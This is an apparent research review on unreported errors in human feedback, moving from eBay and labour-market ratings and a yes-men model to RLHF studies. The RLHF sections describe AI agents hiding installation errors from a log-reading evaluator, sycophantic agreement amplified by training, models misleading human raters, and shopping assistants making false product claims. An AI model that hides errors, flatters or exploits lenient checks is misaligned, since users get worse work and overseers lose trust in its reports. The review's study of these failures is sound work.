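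*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) reports that complaints rose at first, as buyers reacted to sales from before the change. Hui and colleagues found that the share of negative ratings then fell by 50%, while formal disputes fell by 17%. Buyers also rated 62% of sales, down from 68%, so some dissatisfied buyers may have stopped rating.

Better evidence comes from a separate set of star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year earlier. Sellers saw only their averages, so buyers could leave these ratings without much fear of retaliation both before and after the change. Klein and colleagues found that sellers' average rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars, with larger gains for those who had started with lower scores. That small difference was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Service probably improved,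 though perhaps by less than the fall in negative ratings suggests. Neither team had a comparison group that kept the old rules.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Klein and colleagues found no increase in sellers leaving the site and concluded that existing sellers had made more effort. Hui and colleagues attribute 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers losing business or leaving. They argue that Klein and colleagues' sample, drawn a year before the change, contained too many established sellers who were unlikely to quit.

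Many dissatisfied buyers kept silent even after the rule change. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes a later study of 44 million US sales in October 2011. Of those sales, 0.39% drew negative feedback and 1% led to a formal dispute, so most disputes came without a negative rating. Buyers who complained publicly still risked harassment or even a lawsuit, and it was safer to say nothing.

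eBay is a case of low reporting, because buyers had received the goods and knew what was wrong with them. Their fear of a bad rating in return has no direct counterpart when someone rates a chatbot, which can't damage the user's reputation. It may have one when a colleague submits the AI system's work and wants it approved. But mild dissatisfaction can go unreported without any fear at all. The eBay estimates support Tang and colleagues' suspicion that minor coding errors are the ones most often missing from the record.

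### Rating inflation on an online labour market

A record can also lose information even when everyone fills it in. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply. Some of the increase came from raters who were more satisfied, but the researchers attribute at least 35–45% of it to lower standards. The published version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), reports that ratings became more positive over time in five marketplaces.

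Their explanation is that a rating is only "bad" compared with what others get. If most workers receive four stars out of five, four stars does a worker no harm. But if some employers round up out of kindness and the average rises to perhaps 4.5, workers with four stars begin to lose jobs. An employer whose opinion of the work hasn't changed must now give five stars to avoid hurting the worker, which pushes the average up again. The process slows only when most scores are near the maximum. On the ride-hailing service Uber, nearly 90% of standard trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars, according to research quoted by the education site tutor2u.

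The labour market also asked employers for private ratings, which it promised not to show to the worker or to other employers. Employers were candid in these ratings, but the scores began to inflate when the platform later made this kind of feedback public. This is unusually direct evidence of underreporting, since the private ratings show that employers had noticed the poor work and were willing to describe it in private.

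People who rate AI output have less reason to be kind, because a low score doesn't threaten the model's livelihood. In the usual RLHF comparison, one of the two answers has to lose, so a rater can't inflate both. Thumbs-up and star ratings could drift upwards, but a uniform rise would do little harm to training that depends on differences between scores, unless it left good and bad answers both with the top mark. Inflated ratings would be a bigger problem for a company that releases a model once its average rating passes a fixed threshold, since lower standards alone could push the model past it.

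### Subordinates who report what the boss believes

In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explains why workers might hide their real findings even from a manager who wants the truth. His paper presents a theoretical model, not a measurement, but the model is closer to RLHF than any of the cases above.

A manager asks a worker to investigate something, such as how much a project will cost. Nobody can check the answer objectively in time to set the worker's pay, so the manager compares the report with their own rough estimate and pays more if the two are close. This encourages the worker to investigate, because two honest estimates of the same thing tend to agree. But a worker who has some idea of what the manager thinks can also earn more by shifting the report towards it.

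A simplified version shows how far. Suppose the worker's research points to a cost of 60, and the worker has gathered that the manager expects about 100. The two estimates are equally reliable, and the worker knows nothing else about the cost. Let v be the variance of the worker's error in reading the manager's opinion, as a multiple of the error variance of either estimate. The manager's opinion contains real information, so even an honest worker should give it some weight:

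- weight in the most accurate report: 1 / (2 + v)
- weight in the best-paid report: 2 / (2 + v)

The best-paid report always gives the manager's opinion twice the weight it deserves. If v is 2, an honest worker reports 70 and a yes-man reports 80. If the worker knows the manager's opinion perfectly, v is 0, and the honest worker reports 80 and the yes-man 100. The worker's research then has no effect on the best-paid report, so the worker has no financial reason to do any, and low reporting leads to low inspection as well.

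Stronger rewards for agreement lead to more effort but less honesty, and Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better with weak incentives or even flat pay.

An AI system trained on human ratings is in a similar position to the worker, even without a career or fear of a boss, because its reward depends on what an evaluator believes about the answer. But a yes-man still knows what the research found and could tell somebody else, whereas training changes the model itself, so it may not retain a better answer. Prendergast's remedy of flat pay is also hard to apply to AI. A worker on flat pay may still do a decent job out of habit or professional pride, but a model that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing from the reward about which answers are better.

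## How does training reward an error that nobody reports?

In RLHF, an answer's reward depends on how good it looks to an evaluator, who may have seen only part of what the AI system did. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands and return a short summary, and a chatbot can draw on web pages that the user never opens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training rewards in such cases.

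### An evaluator who sees only the log

Their main example is an agent that has to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on a graphics card. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it with ordinary logging, or attempt it with error messages discarded. The evaluator reads only the log. A successful installation leaves a message in the log whether or not errors are discarded. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

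Suppose the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of omitting a failure. With the illustrative values below, the evaluator would then value a silent log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Installation failed openly | −4 | Error message | −4 |
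| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −1 |
| Agent skipped the job | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

If half of all attempts succeed, the agent's options compare like this:

| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install with ordinary logging | 1 | 1 |
| Install and discard errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −1 |

Training on this evaluator's preferences would teach the agent to discard errors, although ordinary logging is better for the user. Training would stop rewarding hidden errors only if the evaluator thought that more than 80% of silent logs hid a failure, because it would then rate a silent log below one that openly shows an error.

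Lang and colleagues call the total value of what happens during a task its return. They distinguish the true return, G, from the return as the evaluator sees it, G_obs. G_obs is the average true return across everything the evaluator thinks could have produced the visible record, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, because it treats the evaluator as having seen everything.

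The evaluator overestimates a piece of work when G_obs is above G, and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a trained system can go wrong, compared with a system that does what is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the system's work by more on average, and the work looks better.
- Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates the work by less on average, but the work is worse.

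The agent that discards errors shows deceptive inflation. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification. In a second example, an agent installs a package, and the default log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job will give it a low rating. The agent can avoid this by turning on detailed logging, which adds text the evaluator would prefer not to read. The evaluator then knows what happened, but the user would have been better off with the default log. Telling evaluators to distrust silence could therefore replace hidden errors with unnecessary logging.

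Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF's best system isn't truly the best, and the truly best system isn't RLHF's best, the trained system must show at least one of these faults. The proof starts from an identity:

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained system's work looks better than the truly best system's but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained system must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation makes it a case of deceptive inflation, because its work also looks better, while less underestimation makes it a case of overjustification, because its work is also worse. The theorem doesn't determine how large either effect will be.

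Lang and colleagues assume little about the evaluator's beliefs, which can be biased or wrong. But they do assume that the same events always produce the same visible record, and that evaluators compare two records by the expected return of each, picking the higher one more often as the gap widens. Real people don't calculate like this, but Lang and colleagues expect people's mistakes to cause problems at least as bad.

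The evaluator's beliefs also stay fixed while the agent changes. Once the agent in the example always attempts the installation and discards errors, every silent log comes from a failed installation, but the evaluator still puts the chance of a failure at 20%. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing the work. Real evaluators are probably somewhere between these two. They may become suspicious after a few broken installations, but only if they hear about them.

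In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent switched between hiding errors and ordinary logging exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, so that it could correct for the evaluator's limited view. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases. It failed in one version of the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. The algorithm therefore can't learn how much the user values one of these outcomes over the other from any number of the evaluator's choices.

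### How optimisation enlarges a small advantage

Lang and colleagues describe the result of training if it finds the highest-scoring behaviour. In practice, developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a model from the base model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how much a behaviour changes under such a limit. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour.

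Let r be an answer's reward and β the strength of optimisation. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a behaviour that each answer either shows or doesn't, this gives

new share − old share = Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

where the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common if its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive and less common if it is negative.

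Suppose 30% of a base model's answers hide a flaw and score 1, while the rest disclose it and score 0. At β = 1, the answers that hide the flaw have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.7 for the others. Their share of all answers rises to 0.82 / 1.52, or 54%. At β = 2, it rises to 76%.

Raters don't need to be very lenient for this to happen. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, a reward gap of 1 means that raters shown both kinds of answer choose the one with the hidden flaw 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, but optimisation at β = 5 still raises the share of answers with hidden flaws to 54%.

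The share of answers that hide a flaw after training also depends on the share before it. If only 0.1% of the base model's answers hide a flaw, training at β = 2 with a reward gap of 1 raises that to only 0.7%. In this idealised picture, training changes how often the model does things it could already do, so a behaviour that never occurs can't increase at all.

Under weak optimisation, answers that hide a flaw become more common if they score higher on average than answers that admit it. Under strong optimisation, a few exceptional scores can make them more common even if their average is lower. Suppose that evaluators see through 95% of the hidden flaws and score those answers −1, but are so impressed by the other 5% that they score them 4. Answers that admit the flaw still score 0. Hiding a flaw now scores −0.75 on average, and at β = 0.1 the hidden share falls slightly, from 30% to 29%.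 At β = 1 it rises to 57%, because the few answers that fooled the evaluators become much more common. A high detection rate therefore doesn't guarantee that training will discourage an error.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, though the scores favoured the corrections on the majority.

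The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This is a simple form of optimisation that gets stronger with more answers. Agreement with the user's error increased on prompts where the reward favoured it and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap matters, and it suggests that RLHF can make a model more truthful on most questions while making it more sycophantic on a large minority.

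Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average e^(βr) among agreeing answers / average e^(βr) among correcting answers)

or zero, if this is negative. If the answers with hidden flaws in the first example were agreeing answers, the penalty would be 1, exactly cancelling their advantage, and their share would return to 30%. Among all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least.

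Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement, and developers must know which prompts contain a false belief. It would be harder to apply to unreported errors in general, because the program would have to detect errors that evaluators missed. A developer with such a program could use it to correct the ratings directly.

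### Experiments with evaluators who couldn't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early test of these ideas on human evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after the models were trained. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about long passages, giving them three minutes per answer. Another 10 people, all computing or engineering students, had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

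| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong approvals before RLHF | Wrong approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved.

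The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests and were harder to read. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

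The question-answering results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the study's code. During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information for the language model to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument but not the story, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer.

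Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. Missing information therefore explains most of the difference.

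They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, but they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read. The original researchers responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because busy evaluators can't read long documents either.

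That defence has some merit, but it changes what the experiment is about. If nothing in the reward distinguishes right from wrong, training can only improve how convincing an answer looks, and people were more convinced. This supports Lang and colleagues' account of what happens when evaluators can't see enough, but it is little evidence of how often developers train under such conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after such a case).

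Two later papers found an even larger effect, but with a simulated evaluator. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products when the customer could see at most the price. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations at the end, before finding out whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. During training, satisfaction rose and the real value of the purchases fell, until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing.

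*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what such assistants said about the cheapest product. The table shows how often an assistant claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
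| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the assistant "believed" about the feature from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims to customers depended much less on these probabilities. Training seems to have changed what the assistant reported more than what it could work out. In this respect it resembled Prendergast's yes-man, who knows what the research found but reports something else.

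In another version of the training in the first paper, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. With this change, the real value of purchases rose along with satisfaction, and the assistant was more willing to admit that no product met the customer's needs. The two versions differed mainly in what the customer knew when giving feedback, so this is fairly strong evidence that premature feedback caused the false claims.

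These effects would probably differ in size in real shops. The simulated customer couldn't check a claim before rating it, whereas a real one can read the product page or return the television. The people in these studies tested finished assistants or checked labels that another language model had assigned to the answers. They didn't supply the training feedback.

### Does a lenient test suite teach a model to cheat?

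Automated tests allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can train the same model against a lenient and a strict version of the same checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment on a widely used set of short programming tasks. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. A later project added about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra ones, using the same 250 tasks and the same amount of computing for both. The main criteria were fixed before the experiment ran.

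The lenient tests did almost no measurable harm. After 400 training steps, the models trained with strict tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 new tasks than those trained with lenient tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptable. Both groups had improved on the base model.

The models didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests either. Zhang counted "suspect" passes, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Their share didn't grow in two other model families, or in new 800-step runs of both. For one of the two families, though, the 800-step experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise.

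Zhang examined all 2,821 suspect passes in the main experiment and judged that about 48% contained wrong code. In the others, the extra tests were often at fault. The lenient tests also raised recorded training performance by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new tasks.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most tasks with persistent suspect passes. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce suspect passes.

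The training method helps explain why these errors didn't take over. It compares eight attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one over the right one. Suspect code received all of the reward only when every passing program in a group was suspect, which happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed.

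Training can increase the share of a model's errors that tests miss, even when it rewards correct programs and undetected errors equally. Suppose that 50% of a model's programs are right, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 40% fail. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with a reward of 1 for passing and β = 2, these shares become 76%, 15% and 8%. The true error rate falls from 50% to 24%, and wrong programs make up the same fraction of passing programs as before, so the model has become a better programmer without learning to cheat. But the tests now miss about two in three of its errors, up from one in five.

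This result is evidence against the idea that a model will learn to exploit any lenient checker. The evidence is limited, though, because the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and the gaps differed from task to task. A trick that worked on one task was probably useless on the next, whereas Cursor's Composer could escape a penalty on any difficult task by producing a broken tool call, so the same behaviour worked repeatedly. The programming experiment with human evaluators also rewarded models for passing simple tests, and their wrong programs did become more convincing. That experiment used larger models and harder problems, but its truncated prompts and programs make the two results difficult to compare.

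### When lenience does little harm

Shapira and colleagues prove that training leaves a behaviour's frequency unchanged if the behaviour is uncorrelated with the exponentiated reward. In the extreme case, an evaluator approves everything, so every answer gets the same reward and the model neither improves nor gets worse.

An evaluator who misses errors at random does somewhat better. Suppose right answers always score 1, and the evaluator catches half of all errors, whatever they look like. Caught errors score 0 and missed ones score 1, so over many ratings the reward model learns that wrong answers score 0.5 on average. Right answers still score higher, so training still favours them, but more slowly.

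Lenience is dangerous when it follows a pattern. The table compares three evaluators after training a hypothetical model at β = 2. Before training, the model gets half of its answers right, makes obvious errors in a quarter and makes hidden errors in the other quarter.

| Evaluator | True error rate after training | Recorded error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every error | 11.9% | 11.9% |
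| Notices half of errors, at random | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| Notices 90% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones | 33.0% | 7.7% |

The last two evaluators initially notice the same number of errors. Training with the one whose misses follow a pattern produces the highest true error rate and the lowest recorded rate, because it removes most of the obvious errors and leaves the hidden ones. Stronger optimisation helps much more when the misses are random. At β = 4, the true error rate with the random evaluator falls to 11.9%, matching perfect checking at β = 2. With the patterned evaluator, the true rate is still about 26%, while the recorded rate drops to 3.4%.

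Experiments that Zhang summarises suggest the same thing. Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed test verdicts at random during training, choosing anew each time which to reverse, and found little damage when up to 15% were wrong. Egashira and colleagues (2026) made an arithmetic checker accept the same kinds of wrong answer every time. Depending on which errors it accepted, training stalled below its best level or collapsed. The checker's overall error rate didn't predict the damage.

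Zhang's own tests also accepted the same wrong programs every time, yet did little harm, so a consistent gap isn't always dangerous. The danger seems to depend more on whether the model can often produce the kind of error the tests miss, and whether that error scores better than an honest attempt. An overseer who can't check everything therefore has some reason to pick outputs to check at random. Checking only work that looks suspicious may catch as many errors at first, but it rewards the model for errors that don't look suspicious.

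## Why do paid raters and reviewers let errors through?

Missed errors do more damage in training when they follow a pattern, so it matters why evaluators miss them. Even qualified reviewers can miss most errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

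That figure could combine several kinds of failure. A doctor may have skimmed a message (low inspection), read it closely without spotting the error (low detection), or had a doubt and not reported it (low reporting). More time might reduce skimming, but it won't help doctors who dislike objecting.

### Fatigue

Tired raters probably read less carefully, so they would inspect less and detect fewer errors. The little evidence for this comes from small studies that didn't measure missed errors.

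*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Between the first batch and the seventh, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

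Only two of the three students showed a consistent rise, though, and the runs are short. If you shuffled the finished dataset, the average run would be about 1.6, because most of the tweets are negative or neutral. A careful annotator could produce runs almost as long as the late runs, and a batch with fewer positive tweets would make the runs longer still.

The students sped up as well, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they disagreed no more often on tweets they had labelled quickly. The time between their sessions predicted disagreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Gaps were longer in the later batches, which coincided with deadlines and the end of term. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame falling engagement. But students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute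 may have been sitting together and comparing notes, which would have inflated the early agreement.

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) reports that annotators showed signs of fatigue after an hour, but gives no measurements to support this. The claim is a single sentence in the conclusion of a study comparing two labelling tools. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for two 25-minute periods, and all ten completed more labels in the second.

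Neither study shows that tired people accept more wrong answers. It is still reasonable to suspect fatigue, since people who rate AI output for a living work much longer than 50 minutes.

### Mistakes that raters share

Collecting more ratings helps with raters' random mistakes, but not with mistakes that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause these shared mistakes. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Such a rater might read both answers properly, notice a mistake in the more soothing one and choose that answer anyway, so strain would mainly affect what raters report, not what they notice.

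Suppose that strained raters supply 20% of the labels, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the soothing answer wins 53% of comparisons. Collecting another million labels under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of that 53%, but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

Training can enlarge even a three-point shift. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, optimisation at β = 5 would raise the share of soothing answers from half the model's output to about 65%.

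Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions but have no data confirming any of them. One is that a rater's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing material, which only someone with access to individual raters' records could check. Another is that affected models should be unusually soothing when users describe trauma or loneliness, but not when they ask neutral questions. Outsiders can test this, but a positive result would be ambiguous because a company might have made its model soothing on purpose.

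### Rare errors are easier to miss

The evidence for shared mistakes is much better when the thing people are looking for is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

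A leading explanation involves two thresholds: how long people search before giving up, and how much evidence they need before they call something a target. Giving up sooner means they inspect less, and demanding more evidence makes them more likely to see a target but judge it harmless.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that none was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average may overstate the effect. Novices and professionals such as radiologists didn't reliably differ.

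Demanding more evidence before flagging an answer can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase is nine times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer containing the phrase has a 90% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 8%, and a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will let it pass. But a missed error can do far more harm than a false alarm, and if it does more than 11 times as much, the reviewer should still flag the answer.

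Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. If their title is right, people miss most rare targets because they fail to inspect properly. Inattention is hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold for reporting a target, because someone who stops paying attention and answers "nothing there" by default will also report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms.

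Adding more raters doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Majority votes missed even more, and bigger groups did worse than smaller ones.

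This happens because a majority vote exaggerates what the typical rater does. If seven raters judge independently, their majority misses only 29% of errors when each rater misses 40%, but 71% when each misses 60%. Adding raters therefore helps only if the typical rater misses less than about half of the errors. In the same experiments, voting did reduce misses when 25% of the cells were blasts.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform mixed in images with known answers, told people whether they had got those right, and used them to award prizes. When 20% of the known images were also blasts, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images. When half of the known images were blasts, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although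 the unlabelled images hadn't changed. People's expectations therefore affected what they reported.

The misses also carried over into AI systems. In the condition with few known blasts, labels pooled from nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

Reviewers can miss one kind of error because it is rare and still catch others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for illegal items and found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer might likewise catch familiar bugs and miss an unusual one.

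### When rarity makes people see more problems

People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent.

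The effect extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral ones as threatening. People who reviewed research proposals rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. When Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told people after each answer whether they were right, people missed more of the rare items (the low-prevalence effect). Without that feedback, people widened the category. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments with feedback after every answer. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, removing feedback eliminated the low-prevalence effect but didn't reliably cause people to widen the category.

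Feedback may matter mainly because it shows people how rare the target is. The students who missed half the blast cells got no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them what share of the cells were blasts.

As an AI system improves, the two effects would distort its recorded error rate in opposite directions. Suppose its true error rate falls from 50% to 1%, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. The recorded rate would fall from 46.5% to 0.7%, so the improvement would look proportionally larger than it was. Missed errors would still fall, from 3.5% of outputs to 0.3%. If reviewers widened their idea of an error instead, they would start to flag clumsy phrasing and debatable choices, and the improvement would look smaller than it was.

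Raters who answer test questions with known solutions all day are probably more prone to the low-prevalence effect, since they keep seeing from the solutions how rare errors are. Raters seem more likely to widen their idea of what counts as an error when there is no answer key, for example when a developer judges whether code is well designed. This is a guess, because the people in these experiments judged images, dots and short proposals, not AI-written answers.

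### Confident wording

Raters are also less likely to report errors in an answer that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
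|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' results rank the three styles in exactly the wrong order. Crowdworkers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did for cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often for assertive ones.

The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style, and they knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between workers and researchers on assertive answers is too large for these problems to explain easily.

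The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Confident wording may have led them to skip this step, which would lower inspection. It probably lowered detection too, because workers marked only 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive while the researchers marked 10.5%, and noticing repetition doesn't require looking anything up.

A factual error may lower an answer's rating only slightly, even when a person could have spotted it. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors in 900 outputs while a different group rated their overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. The second group may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared. Workers who had just gone through the list of error types gave overall ratings that matched the errors more closely, which suggests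 that raters overlook some errors because nobody asks about them.

Overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). Training on such ratings could therefore make a model sound more confident, and raters would then catch fewer of its errors in the next round. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that this training increases assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. But the models also differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, and the effect could be larger or smaller in current systems.

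### Time and pay

The workers in these experiments had good conditions by industry standards, but the payment scheme still discouraged careful checking. They earned 60p for each pair of answers they checked for errors, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers, looking for seven or more kinds of error in each, and verifying any facts. A worker who spent ten minutes on each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour.

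The rules mainly punished obvious carelessness. Workers needed a 100% approval rating from earlier tasks to take part, and they risked having their work rejected if they failed an attention check. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, workers rated it lower than the answer it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They probably missed so many factual errors because they didn't look things up. Most of the outputs had no answer key, so they could skip this step at little risk. Payment per item therefore mainly affects how thoroughly workers check the answers they read.

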